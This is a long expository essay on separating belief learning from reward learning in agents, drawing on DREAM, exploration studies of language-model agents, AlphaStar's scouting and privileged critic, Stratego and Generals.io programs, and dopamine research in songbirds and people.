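A designer could avoid changing the agent's goals by cancelling the penalty with an equal reward when the uncertainty ends for any reason, including the end of the episode. Without discounting, these penalties and rewards add up to zero whatever the agent does, so they can speed up learning but cannot change which policy is best. This version would therefore not get the agent to open the letter.

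A more basic problem is that false certainty also ends the dread. If reward trains the agent's beliefs, the agent can escape the penalty without looking, by becoming convinced that there is no lion. The hack therefore works reliably only alongside a separate epistemic learner, whose beliefs reward cannot alter, although the commenter presented it as an alternative to one.

### A separate policy for exploring

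Liu and colleagues' solution, DREAM, trains one policy to explore and another to perform the task. It is for agents that practise on many related problems, such as cooking in different kitchens, and then face a new one. The agent can use the first episode to explore, and only the rewards in later episodes count.

During training, every kitchen has an identification number, which a network turns into a code for the task policy. The task policy can therefore learn to cook without first having to search for things. Training also penalises information in the code that does not help to earn reward, so the code should keep the location of the fridge and drop the colour of the walls.

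The exploration policy earns a reward whenever a new observation makes the code easier to infer, minus a small penalty for each step. This reward does not depend on how well the agent can cook, so it avoids the chicken-and-egg problem. In a new kitchen, the agent explores, infers the code from what it has seen and passes it to the task policy. DREAM follows the middle position on beliefs, in which the task determines what is worth knowing and a prediction score measures whether the agent has learned it.

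In one test, coloured buses led to unknown destinations, and a map showed where each one went. Only DREAM learned to visit the map. Two methods that learned to explore from the final reward did no better than agents that did not explore. Even ideal Thompson sampling fell short, because it would guess where the buses went and ride one instead of reading the map. In a three-dimensional navigation task, only DREAM learned to read a sign that gave the information it needed.

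DREAM requires a set of labelled training problems that resemble the new one. It also ignores rewards and penalties during the exploration episode, apart from the penalty for each step. If a lion mauled the agent while it was exploring, the injury would not count. This leaves out the conflict Feldbaum studied, in which the agent has to learn while its mistakes already matter.

### Information-seeking by language-model agents

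Agents built on language models can search, run tests and ask questions before they act. *Before Agents Decide* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2026) argues that designers of these agents pay too little attention to whether the evidence is ready for a decision. An agent may first need to find missing evidence, rearrange what it has, or test a system to see how it responds.

Training on task reward can weaken this behaviour. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) put agents in text-based environments, including a simulated household, and told them to explore for up to 100 steps without a task. They measured coverage, the share of listed important places, objects and possible actions that each agent discovered. Reinforcement learning on tasks reduced the average coverage of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, from 28.5 to 18.8 per cent, and that of Qwen2.5-7B from 22.2 to 12.6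 per cent.

They then added exploration practice, rewarded by coverage, with one exploration attempt for every five task attempts. This raised Qwen3-4B's task success rate from 73.9 to 77.2 per cent, and to 79.5 per cent when it could explore before starting. The agent trained only on tasks gained nothing from exploring first. In failed attempts, it repeated the same actions 63 per cent of the time and sought information 1 per cent of the time, compared with 25 and 7.5 per cent for the agent that had practised exploring.

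Poor exploration could also do harm. When the original Qwen3-4B explored first and then used its own notes, its success rate fell by 2.2 points. As with Iqbal and Rainforth's fixed rules, extra information did not help an agent that could not use it well.

These results do not show that language models in general explore too little. Claude Opus 4.5, a much more capable model, covered 89.5 per cent of the list without the special training, and its notes raised Qwen3-4B's success rate by 8.6 points. Someone must also write the list in advance for the coverage reward, which gives credit for every item whether or not a later task requires it.

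An agent trained on reward can also learn to check too rigidly. Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, trained Qwen3-8B to answer questions about data files in unknown formats. The model could test part of the format first or run its code immediately, and each action reduced the final reward by an amount that varied between tasks. After reinforcement learning, it always began with a test, even when running the code would have reduced the reward only slightly.

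They then trained a small separate network to predict the format from the file name and gave its probabilities to the agent, an arrangement like design (c). The agent now adjusted its choices to the costs, and its average reward after training rose from 0.259 to 0.268. The gain was small, but the evidence was less certain than in a toy problem, because the file name identified each part of the format only about two times in three.

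The toy problem was to find a prize in one of three boxes. Checking a box reduced the value of the prize, so the agent should guess without checking only if its most likely box had a higher probability than the fraction of the prize left after a check. Without training, Qwen3-8B followed the best strategy in 23 per cent of cases when it did not know the probabilities and 94 per cent when it did. An agent without the probabilities could not have worked out the best strategy, so the comparison shows mainly that the model could use accurate beliefs once it had them. Even with the probabilities, it followed the best strategy in only 20 per cent of cases when the researchers stopped it from reasoning before it answered.

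A model's stated intention to explore is a poor guide to how much it learns. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), reasoning models mentioned exploration in 92 per cent of their reasoning traces, but a stronger stated intention to explore was not associated with gaining more information. The correlation became positive when the models could use a tool that calculated statistical uncertainty. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) measured agents' actions instead. The agents generally gathered information early and then moved towards the goal, but some models gathered much more than others.

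## How AlphaStar dealt with the fog of war

Scouting in StarCraft II takes units and attention away from other tasks, and it may reveal bad news, so a reader of Alexander's post asked how AlphaStar overcame the fear of checking. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes a program trained without a separate learner for beliefs or a bonus for finding things out.

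### What AlphaStar could see

At each step, AlphaStar received a list of up to 512 units and other objects, an overview map, and some statistics about its own side. The list left out enemy units hidden by the fog, but it could include snapshots of enemy buildings there. Vinyals and colleagues' table of inputs shows that one layer of the map marked which places were currently visible, but not what the fog hid elsewhere.

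Like human players, AlphaStar was also limited by a camera, and saw full detail only within a rectangle of 32 by 20 game units. If an enemy unit was outside this rectangle but not hidden by fog, the list gave its position and owner but not its type or health.

AlphaStar could gather information by sending a unit into the fog with an ordinary move order or by moving the camera. It also chose how long to wait before its next observation. The wait averaged 370 milliseconds but could last several seconds.

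When AlphaStar sent a worker to scout, that worker stopped gathering resources. Moving the camera probably left fewer actions for commanding units, because AlphaStar could carry out at most 22 different actions in any five seconds. In a test of agents that had only learned to imitate people, agents restricted to a camera view beat the game's built-in "elite" bot in 87 per cent of games, and agents without that restriction won 96 per cent. A preliminary version of AlphaStar without the camera restriction won all ten of its games against two professionals in December 2018, but an early prototype with a camera lost a follow-up game to one of them.

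### A memory with no map to fill in

AlphaStar's policy used every observation and action since the start of the game. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, carried this information from step to step. If a scout saw an enemy base and then died, only the LSTM could preserve most of what it had seen.

AlphaStar's total loss had terms for winning, estimating future reward, staying close to human play and keeping some randomness in the choice of actions. No term directly trained the network to keep a record of the enemy, predict hidden units or fill in the dark parts of the map. AlphaStar is therefore closest to design (a), in which a network holds beliefs only if they help it earn reward.

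AlphaStar differs from a pure case of design (a) because it also learned by imitating people. Suppose a human player sees that the enemy is preparing aircraft and starts building air defences a minute later. A network trained to predict the player's orders will do better if it remembers the aircraft. Imitation could therefore have trained the network to retain useful information long before AlphaStar won a game by using it.

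That explanation is plausible but untested. Unlike Lambrechts and colleagues in their maze experiments, Vinyals and colleagues did not try to decode beliefs from the agent's memory. They also reported no experiment in which they removed the memory.

### From copying people to winning

Training began with 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22 per cent. At each step, the network predicted the player's next action. Vinyals and colleagues then continued this training on 16,000 games won by much stronger players. Imitation alone produced an agent that ranked above 84 per cent of human players.

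AlphaStar was then trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for winning a game, 0 for a draw and −1 for losing, and no discount for delay. The lack of a discount matters for scouting because a decision not to scout may lose the game much later. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, a defeat 1,000 steps away would have counted for only about 0.00004 of a point, instead of a full point, when AlphaStar decided whether to scout.

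Two further terms kept AlphaStar close to human play. One was a penalty for choosing actions with different probabilities from the imitation policy, measured by KL divergence. For example, if the imitation policy would send out a scout 30 per cent of the time in some situation and reinforcement learning lowered this to 20 per cent, the divergence would be only about 0.03. If it lowered it to 1 per cent, the divergence would be about 0.3 or 0.8, depending on which policy comes first in the formula. AlphaStar could therefore adjust a human habit with little penalty, but abandoning one had to earn enough extra reward to outweigh a much larger penalty.

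The other term was a reward for following a human strategy, which the paper calls z. Each z came from a recorded game and listed the first 20 units and buildings that the player made, along with what the player had over the whole game. AlphaStar earned more reward for matching the list more closely. Each type of this reward was active only a quarter of the time, and in some of the training AlphaStar was free to choose its own strategy. Since z didn't record where the player looked, any human scouting habits must have come mainly from imitation and the penalty.

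AlphaStar practised against a league of other agents, which grew to almost 900 players over 44 days. The league included past versions of AlphaStar, and AlphaStar played most often against the ones it found hardest to beat. In one formula, the chance of meeting an opponent is proportional to (1 − x)<sup>p</sup>, where x is AlphaStar's win rate against it. If p is 2, an opponent that AlphaStar beats 50% of the time is chosen 25 times as often as one it beats 90% of the time. The league also contained "exploiters", agents meant to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole.

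A varied league makes scouting more useful. AlphaStar would gain little by scouting an opponent that always did the same thing, just as the walker gains little by looking when a lion is almost certainly present or absent. And if AlphaStar had stopped scouting, an exploiter could have learned to beat it with a surprise attack.

### Why bad news did not teach it to stop looking

AlphaStar's reward depended on the result of the game, not on what AlphaStar saw during play. An enemy army does at least as much damage when hidden as when visible, so AlphaStar could not improve its reward by failing to notice one. Ned's fright and the dread of opening a tax letter are different because the discovery itself causes the unpleasant feeling.

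AlphaStar's critic was privileged, meaning that during training it received the opponent's observations as well as AlphaStar's own. If its estimate of the final result had dropped whenever a scout found an army, the critic could have produced something like fear, but it already had information about the army before the scout arrived. AlphaStar needed only its policy to choose actions, so Vinyals and colleagues could leave the critic out of real matches.

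In the lion example, there is a 10 per cent chance of a lion, looking loses the walker 1 point and fleeing loses 5. If the look reveals a lion, an ordinary critic's prediction falls from −0.5 to −5, an error of −4.5. A privileged critic already receives the hidden information, so it predicts −5 both before and after the walker sees the lion, or 0 both times if there is no lion. Its error is zero in either case.

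The walker must still learn that looking is worthwhile, and the signal for this comes when it chooses whether to look. Suppose it looks half the time and otherwise flees without looking. The table shows how much better or worse each choice turns out than the critic predicted beforehand.

| Critic and choice | Lion near (10%) | No lion (90%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary critic, walker looks | −2.75 | +2.25 | +1.75 |
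| Ordinary critic, walker flees | −1.75 | −1.75 | −1.75 |
| Privileged critic, walker looks | −0.50 | +2.00 | +1.75 |
| Privileged critic, walker flees | +0.50 | −2.00 | −1.75 |

The averages are the same, so the walker learns to look under either critic, but the privileged critic halves the variance of the policy's updates. Looking still counts slightly against the walker when a lion is near, because a walker that already knew about the lion would have fled at once and kept the point.

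Vinyals and colleagues say they showed the critic the opponent's observations to reduce variance. They do not discuss fear of scouting, so the connection with Alexander's puzzle is an inference from the arithmetic. An ordinary critic can also resolve the puzzle if it is calibrated, because its errors average zero when the walker looks. The privileged critic removes the individual errors, which would otherwise have to cancel out over many games.

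Another obstacle is that an agent may not yet respond well to signs of danger, like the walker that learned not to look because it fled from only half the lions it saw. AlphaStar's training included the upgoing policy update, which may have helped with this. If AlphaStar followed a decision with a move that was worse than the critic's estimate, the update replaced the results from that point on with the estimate. A later blunder therefore lowered the score of an earlier good decision by less.

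When this walker sees a lion, the critic's estimate is −52.5, the average of −5 for fleeing and −100 for staying. The upgoing update would count −5 when the walker fled and −52.5 when it stayed. Looking would then appear to lose 3.9 points on average instead of 6.25, which is better than the 5 lost by fleeing without looking. But AlphaStar combined the upgoing update with a more conventional one that counted blunders in full, so in this example one update would favour looking and the other would favour fleeing without looking. In a simplified test, adding the upgoing update raised AlphaStar's average win rate from 73 to 82 per cent. The paper does not report whether it also led to more scouting.

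### Removing the opponent's view and the human data

Vinyals and colleagues measured the effect of the privileged critic by training agents against a fixed set of opponents, on one map and with one of the game's three races. Agents whose critic received the opponent's observations won 82 per cent of their games on average, compared with 22 per cent for agents whose critic did not.

This is a very large effect, but it can't show how much of the improvement came from scouting, because a less noisy training signal helps an agent learn everything, including how to build an economy and control its units in battle.

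A second set of tests removed human data. On the rating scale used below, a program that never acts scores 0, the built-in "very easy" bot scores 418, and the built-in "elite" bot scores 603.

| How the agent learned | Rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with no human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning, starting from the imitation policy | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for leaving human play | 1,400 |
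| The same, with the reward for following z as well | 1,540 |

Without human data, the agent did worse than the "very easy" bot. Vinyals and colleagues explain that useful strategies in StarCraft take thousands of correct steps, which an agent is very unlikely to find by trying things at random. For example, an agent that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse at first if it tries aircraft, which it has not learned to use. Scouting can pose the same problem.

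Starting from human play was not enough either. Without the penalty, reinforcement learning added only 84 points to the imitation agent's rating. Including the penalty added another 380. One explanation is that during reinforcement learning, an agent loses useful habits it learned from people unless something preserves them. The penalty may also have helped by keeping AlphaStar's practice games varied.

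AlphaStar may therefore have coped with the fog of war largely because it never had to discover scouting for itself. It started by copying people who already scouted, and the penalty discouraged it from stopping. This too is an inference, because the experiments measured ratings, not how often each agent scouted.

### When a privileged critic misleads

Giving a critic hidden information can also make it harder for an agent to learn to gather information itself. In *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, Baisero and Amato (2021) analyse critics that receive the true state of the environment but not the agent's history, and so have no record of what the agent has found out.

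One of their test tasks, Heaven-Hell, has a fork with heaven on one side and hell on the other. The agent can find out which is which by visiting a priest elsewhere. Suppose heaven is worth 1 point and hell −1. At the fork, an agent that has visited the priest can expect 1 point, while one that has to guess can expect 0. The state is the same in both cases, because the visit changed only what the agent knows. If the agent has visited the priest before half of its arrivals at the fork, a critic that sees only the state will predict 0.5 every time.

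Now suppose the agent leaves the fork, visits the priest and comes back. The critic's estimate is 0.5 at both ends of the trip, so the temporal-difference errors along the way add up to zero and the visit gets no credit. If the critic also receives the agent's history, its estimate rises from 0 to 1, and the visit gets credit for the full one-point increase.

Baisero and Amato compared these critics in eight navigation tasks, with 20 training runs for each method. Agents whose critic received only the state failed completely in four of the tasks, including both versions of Heaven-Hell. Only agents whose critic received both the state and the history learned Heaven-Hell at all, and they matched or beat the others in the remaining tasks. *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2024) likewise reports that a critic that depends only on the state biases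 the policy.

The combined critic is safe because its estimates, averaged over the states the agent might be in, equal those of an ordinary critic. In the walker example, the privileged critic's prediction before the choice is −5.5 if there is a lion and −3 if there is not. With a 10% chance of a lion, the average is 0.1 × (−5.5) + 0.9 × (−3) = −3.25, which is the ordinary critic's prediction.

Baisero and Amato suggest that the hidden state helps, even though the average is the same, because it leaves the critic less to learn. An ordinary critic has to infer from a long history what is probably behind the fog. The true state acts as a sample from the belief the critic would otherwise have to learn. They conjecture that any other state drawn from the correct belief would help just as much.

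AlphaStar's critic received its own side's history as well as the opponent's observations, so it could account for whether AlphaStar had scouted. It did not see the full state directly, but *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (Ebi, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) proves that a critic does not need to. A critic that sees the agent's history can also receive any signal that depends on the state without changing the average direction in which the policy learns. The choice of signal affects only how noisy and how fast learning is. In some of the paper's experiments, giving the critic a well-chosen part of the state worked better than giving it the full state.

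The theorem applies only approximately to AlphaStar. It assumes that everything outside the agent is a fixed environment, but some of AlphaStar's opponents were learning at the same time. It also assumes that the critic's estimates are exact.

### Did AlphaStar scout enough?

People who watched AlphaStar's games complained that it scouted little and adapted poorly to its opponents. It still reached Grandmaster level, the highest league, with all three races and placed above 99.8 per cent of ranked players on the European server. But an agent can win many games through good economic management and precise control of its units, so a high rank does not show that it scouted well.

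The paper does not report how often AlphaStar scouted or how it responded to what it found. Vinyals and colleagues published recordings of all its online games, so researchers could count the scouting trips and check whether AlphaStar changed its plans after them. Dario Wünsch, a professional player who worked on the project, said that once AlphaStar had a limited camera, it did not always notice everything when he did several things at once. His observation is evidence of limited attention rather than a failure to send scouts.

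AlphaStar's training gives some reason to take the complaint seriously. The reward for following z encouraged it to complete a plan drawn from a different game, whatever the current opponent was doing. An agent that follows the same plan regardless of what it sees gains nothing from scouting. The penalty for deviating from human play could also have discouraged responses that people rarely make.

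Nothing in AlphaStar's design prevented it from learning to react to what it saw. Its policy had access to everything it had observed, and the human games it copied included players who changed their plans after scouting. The reward for following z was often switched off in training, and the version that played online was free to choose its own strategy. However, these features do not show how well AlphaStar learned to react.

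The online matches were also a weak test of adaptation. AlphaStar played anonymously, so opponents could not study it and return with a strategy to beat it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the matches did not directly measure how easily someone could exploit AlphaStar over repeated games.

### Programs that predict what is hidden

AlphaStar's designers used the opponent's observations to train the critic. They could also have used these observations as targets to train a belief module to predict what was behind the fog. *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* notes that many systems learn beliefs separately from planning, often with the hidden state as the training target.

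StarCraft researchers had already tried something similar. Vinyals and colleagues cite a 2018 "StarCraft defogger" by Gabriel Synnaeve and others as an example of using deep learning to predict future states of the game.

Explicit beliefs are more common in programs that search ahead, because a program cannot simulate the next few moves without assuming something about the hidden part of the current position. AlphaStar did not search, so it avoided this problem. Its network chose actions directly from observations.

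Poker programs such as ReBeL (2020) search from a public belief state, which gives the probability of each hand a player might hold, based on what everyone at the table has seen. This is manageable in Texas hold'em, where two private cards make only 1,326 possible hands. But the computation required grows with the amount of hidden information, as Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) explain in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*. In the board game Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10<sup>33</sup> possible ways.

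Gathering information is also risky in Stratego. A player can identify an unknown piece by attacking it, but the attack reveals both pieces to both players and removes at least one of them from the board, possibly the attacker.

DeepNash, a Stratego program from DeepMind, plays without an explicit belief. According to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), its network outputs an estimate of value, the initial arrangement, which piece to move and where to move it. DeepNash ranked third among players on the Gravon website, but the best human players were still better. Vincent de Boer, a former world champion, wrote in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that its level of play surprised him.

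Sokota and colleagues' program, Ataraxos, does have a separate belief network. They first used self-play to train a network to choose moves and predict results, then trained the belief network on games played by the finished version. They trained it to predict the opponent's hidden pieces in each position from what the player could see, using the game record for the correct answers, so reward had no direct effect on its beliefs.

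During a match, Ataraxos uses the belief network to generate likely arrangements of the hidden pieces. It plays out its candidate moves under each arrangement and estimates how good the resulting positions are. It then adjusts its policy for the current move only, as if these estimates had come from training games, and picks its move from the adjusted policy.

Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in Stratego's history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Training it cost a few thousand dollars, while earlier industrial research on the game had cost millions. This is the strongest result for a separate epistemic learner in a game of this kind, but it doesn't show that the belief network was responsible. Ataraxos also used a much faster simulator and a new training method that makes large changes to the policy early on and small ones later. Ataraxos and DeepNash both learned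 their basic policies without a belief network, and Ataraxos needed one only for its search.

The arrangement also has the indirect weakness of design (c), since the policy determines which examples the belief network is trained on. The network learned how Ataraxos arranges and moves its pieces, and a human might do both differently. Niemeijer had 20 games over three weeks to look for such a weakness, while Ataraxos could not adapt to him. He still lost, so any errors in its beliefs about human opponents were evidently too small to change the result.

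### Fog of war without human data

More recent evidence favours design (a), at least in a simpler game. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for an online strategy game in which each player tries to capture the enemy's base, called the general. Players see only their own squares and those next to them. The agent learned entirely by playing against its current self, without human data or a league, and its reward was +1 for winning and −1 for losing. Its critic received only the player's observations.

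The agent came first in all ten weekly rankings during a two-month test on the game's public server. It beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and by 32 to 18. It also won all 13 of its rated games against Human.exe, a program with hand-written rules for tracking armies in the fog and inferring the enemy general's position. Forming beliefs with hand-written rules therefore did not guarantee better play, although the two programs also differed in almost every other way.

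Straka and colleagues found signs that the agent had learned a belief of its own. Its network has 56 attention heads, which select which inputs to use, and one of them tended to focus on the area where the enemy general was likely to be. The researchers divided the board into 64 patches and compared the head's strongest focus with the general's true position in 2,048 games. After the two sides had met but before the agent had seen the general, the focus was on the correct patch 32 per cent of the time and within one patch of it 79 per cent. Random guesses would have been right 1.6 and 12 per cent of the time.

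In one game, the focus narrowed although the agent had seen nothing new. This may be because an enemy starting nearby would already have attacked, so the lack of an attack made the closer positions less likely. A Bayesian would reason the same way. But Straka and colleagues warn that they have not shown that the head affects the agent's moves, and they found most of the other heads hard to interpret.

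The agent also had help that a pure test of design (a) would leave out. Its designers wrote the rules for its memory, which recorded, for example, where the enemy general was once the agent had seen it. The game shows each player's total army and territory, and the agent received the last 512 values of the opponent's totals. Because an untrained agent almost never captures a distant general by luck, training started with the two generals 2 to 6 steps apart and moved them further apart as the agent improved. This gave the agent some of the help that AlphaStar had got from human games.

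Straka and colleagues still compare their methods with AlphaStar in 2026. Their agent has 15 million weights and trained for seven days on four graphics processors, whereas AlphaStar's league trained twelve agents for 44 days on 32 specialised chips each. It is unknown whether their simpler method would work in StarCraft II. An agent in Generals.io chooses from at most 4,761 options per turn, while AlphaStar had about 10<sup>26</sup> at each step. When AlphaStar was trained by reinforcement learning without human data, it was weaker than the "very easy" bot.

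## Whether brains keep belief and reward learning apart

Alexander's puzzle began with people, who keep recognising lions even when doing so is unpleasant. Both sides have since cited how brains work. Byrnes argues that the main reward signal does not train low-level perception, while Fox thinks reward could, in principle, train even the visual cortex. The dispute is about how a brain learns during its lifetime, not what evolution selected, so experiments on animals and people can help settle it.

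### Which regions reward may not reach

Much of the evidence concerns dopamine, a chemical that some neurons release in short bursts. In *Big picture of phasic dopamine* (2021), Byrnes describes Wolfram Schultz's recordings from dopamine neurons in monkeys. Unexpected juice produced a burst. Once the monkeys had learned that a flash of light preceded the juice, the burst came with the light instead. If the juice then failed to arrive, dopamine fell below its usual level when the juice was due. A temporal-difference error would behave the same way, which is why many neuroscientists think dopamine trains behaviour.

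Byrnes thinks several parts of the brain do not learn from this main signal. According to *Reward Is Not Enough*, low-level perception seems to learn only by predicting sensory input. The brainstem and hypothalamus, which calculate the reward, seem not to learn at all, so they cannot learn to inflate it. Regions that help with the calculation, such as the amygdala, seem to have their own training signals.

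Byrnes's explanation of the lion involves the inferotemporal cortex, which recognises objects. Researchers have found five places in the brain where dopamine rises after something bad happens, and one of them is closely connected to this region. Byrnes suggests that the inferotemporal cortex helps to choose what to look at, and that it receives its own reward signal for finding anything important, whether pleasant or not. Spotting a lion hidden in the grass would then produce a good signal for the inferotemporal cortex, while the regions that planned the walk would still receive a bad one.

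In a comment reprinted in *Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning*, he used this idea to explain why people look at possible lions but leave unpleasant emails unopened. He thinks the main reward signal hardly trains the reaction of turning towards a lion, but does train the deliberate decision to open an email. On this account, people would look at the lion even if their brains calculated that looking wasn't worthwhile.

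These are hypotheses, and Byrnes has since withdrawn some of the support for them. In 2023 he added a notice that his essay on dopamine contained "important errors", and he later told a reader that practically everything in it about neuroanatomy was at least partly wrong. He still mostly stood by its arguments that several training signals would be useful, but those arguments can't establish that the inferotemporal cortex has a separate reward.

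Another commenter, who had trained monkeys for neuroscience experiments, proposed a test but gave no results. A screen would flash several emoji at once. A particular emoji would come with an electric shock for some people, a sweet drink for others, and a slight change in a background hum for the rest. If unpleasant outcomes taught people not to see, they would start to miss the emoji paired with the shock. The commenter expected people to notice it as reliably as the one paired with the drink, and to miss the one paired with the hum more often.

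### Why one reward may not teach a bird to sing

Byrnes's songbird has to learn both how to sing and how much time to spend practising. Suppose its song has a quality between 0 and 10, and is now at 2. An hour spent looking for food earns the bird 3 points. A designer who wants it to become a good singer could try several rewards for an hour of practice:

- **The quality of the song.** Practice earns 2 points, which is less than food earns, so the bird stops practising and never improves.
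- **Ten minus the quality.** Practice now earns 8 points, so the bird keeps singing. But each better note lowers the reward, so the bird learns to sing worse.
- **The improvement in quality.** If the bird improves by 0.01 in an hour, practice earns almost nothing, although a slow learner needs many hours of it.

Byrnes also considers whether the bird could be rewarded for wanting to sing well. He doubts that most birds can have such a complicated thought, or that genes could specify how to detect it in the brain and reward it.

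Using two signals removes the conflict. If the quality of the song trains the notes and 10 minus the quality rewards practice, the bird improves until its song reaches a quality of 7, when looking for food becomes as attractive as practising.

In theory, a single signal could work if the bird had a critic that could predict the benefit of practice months later. But the bird would have to learn to make this prediction from experience, and it grows up only once.

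Both of these signals are rewards, however, so the songbird supports training two kinds of behaviour separately, and only indirectly supports training beliefs separately from behaviour. The bird's judgement of how good its song is comes closer to a belief. *Correctness is its own reward* (2025) points out that an animal practising without outside rewards must build its own measure of good performance. If reward also trained that measure, the bird could get more reward by coming to hear a bad song as a good one.

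Young zebra finches memorise an adult's song when they are about 20 to 40 days old and practise copying it from about 40 to 90 days, according to Gadagkar's *Dopamine for performance evaluation* (2025). This order may protect the memorised song as a standard for practice, since the bird acquires it before it could gain anything by lowering the standard.

### What researchers found in singing birds

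Byrnes wrote that evolution had discovered exactly this two-signal solution, and cited *A hypothesis for basal ganglia-dependent reinforcement learning in the songbird* (Fee and Goldberg, 2011). Fee and Goldberg's working hypothesis was that a bird's song improves because one circuit varies the notes and the basal ganglia, a group of structures involved in learning from reward, use an internal signal to favour the variations that sounded best. This hypothesis is about the first of Byrnes's two signals, the one that trains the notes.

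Later experiments support that part well. In 2016, Gadagkar and colleagues recorded from dopamine neurons that connect to Area X, a part of the basal ganglia specialised for song. While a finch sang, they played a snippet of sound over a chosen syllable half the time, so that the bird seemed to hear itself make a mistake. The neurons became less active after a distorted syllable and more active after a clean one, even though the clean syllable was the bird's normal song.

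This happened because the bird had come to expect mistakes. If a clean syllable is worth 1 and a distorted one 0, the bird expects 0.5, so a clean syllable produces a prediction error of +0.5. If only 20 per cent of the syllables are distorted, the bird expects 0.8 and the error should shrink to +0.2. The neurons did respond less to clean syllables in that case. Two other groups then used light to activate or suppress the same connections whenever a syllable had a certain pitch. Activation moved the song towards that pitch and suppression moved it away, which is evidence that dopamine causes the learning.

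Murdoch, Chen and Goldberg (2018), in *Place preference and vocal learning rely on distinct reinforcers in songbirds*, tested whether the signals that shape a bird's song also shape where it chooses to perch. In one experiment, landing on a particular perch set off a short burst of noise or a flashing light. In another, the trigger was singing a syllable at a low pitch. Each test used five or six birds.

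| Signal | Time spent on the perch that triggered it | Change in pitch to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 86% | 8.8 Hz a day |
| Flashing light | 26% | 0.2 Hz a day (no detectable effect) |

The birds changed their song to avoid the noise, but chose the perch that produced it. They avoided the perch with the light, but did not change their song to escape the light. A single reward for the whole bird could not produce this pattern, because the noise would have to be both good and bad. The birds preferred the noisy perch even while singing, so singing did not make the noise unpleasant.

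The birds preferred the noisy perch even when they were not singing, so their attraction to it may not reflect Byrnes's second signal, in which worse singing makes practice more rewarding. Murdoch and colleagues suggest that silence may be a sign of isolation and danger to a social animal, so the birds may simply have treated the noise as company.

The separation is also incomplete. Roeser, Gadagkar and colleagues (2023), in *Dopaminergic error signals retune to social feedback during courtship*, measured dopamine in Area X and in a neighbouring region outside the song system. Dopamine responded clearly to song errors in all 19 recordings from Area X, but in only two of nine from the neighbouring region. But when thirsty birds saw a light that meant water was available, dopamine rose in both regions. So dopamine in Area X carries information about at least one ordinary reward as well as about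 the song.

The song signal also changed with the bird's goals. When a male sang to a female, the average response to song errors in Area X fell by more than half, while her calls during his song produced a strong response there. Chen, Puzerey and colleagues (2019) found that song learning requires the ventral pallidum, a region usually associated with pleasure, and that this region sends song-error signals to the dopamine neurons. The system that evaluates song therefore overlaps with the one for ordinary rewards, even though its output goes mainly to the song circuits.

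More recent experiments have followed young birds as they learn naturally. The University of Washington's *Fairhall lab and Columbia University researchers join forces on groundbreaking study tracking dopamine in birdsong learning* reports that better attempts at a song raised dopamine and worse ones lowered it, and that these changes predicted how the song would develop. Duke Today's *A Hit of Dopamine Tells Baby Birds When Their Song Practice Is Paying Off* (2025) describes work in which researchers blocked dopamine or another chemical signal, acetylcholine. The birds stopped improving but still sang a lot.

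Of these results, that one is the closest to Byrnes's claim about practice. A young bird's drive to practise does not seem to depend on the signal that improves its song. But that drive could be a fixed urge to sing at a certain age. Byrnes's proposal requires practice to become more rewarding when the song sounds worse, which none of these experiments measured.

### Errors about states and errors about reward

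Studies of people come closer to the distinction between belief and behaviour by comparing two kinds of error. A reward prediction error corresponds to the temporal-difference error. A state prediction error measures how surprising the new situation is, regardless of its value. One common formula is 1 − T(s'|s,a), where T is the learner's current estimate of the probability of reaching state s' after taking action a in state s. If a walker thinks a path has a 10 per cent chance of leading to a river, and it does lead there, the state prediction error is 0.9 whether the walker wanted a swim or a dry route home.

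In 2010, Gläscher and colleagues designed an experiment to separate belief learning from reward learning. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (2013) explains that participants first practised at length learning which states followed from the first choice, and were taught how much the later states were worth only afterwards. To choose well straight away, they had to combine these new values with what they knew about the task, because no reward had yet trained their choices. Participants did this at first, but the influence of that knowledge declined quickly.

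Brain scans linked state errors to areas including the lateral prefrontal cortex, and reward errors to the ventral striatum, which receives a lot of dopamine. *Effects of subclinical depression on prefrontal–striatal model-based and model-free learning* (2021) reports a similar division in 28 people. State errors were associated with activity in the insula and part of the lateral prefrontal cortex, and reward errors with activity in the ventral striatum.

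This is good evidence that the brain calculates both errors, but weaker evidence that reward does not change beliefs. A scan that locates the two errors in different places cannot show where each has its effect. An agent of design (b) also has separate reward and prediction errors, but both change the same weights. To show that a brain resembles design (c), researchers would have to find that the reward error does not alter beliefs.

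Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, found that the brain's reward learning is not fully separate from belief either. They had expected activity in the ventral striatum to reflect a simple learner that repeats whatever earned a reward. It also reflected predictions based on knowledge of how the task worked, and the mix of the two matched the mix in people's choices.

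Starkweather and colleagues reported something similar in mice in 2017, using the odour task that Hennig and colleagues later copied for their networks. In one version, a drop of liquid always followed the odour after a varying delay. Dopamine neurons responded less the later the drop arrived, as if the mouse had grown surer it was coming. In the other version, no drop came on 10 per cent of trials, and later drops produced larger responses, as if the mouse had begun to doubt that one would come.

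Dopamine therefore depends on what the animal believes about something it can't see. This is consistent with design (c), which requires information to pass from belief to reward and forbids only the reverse.

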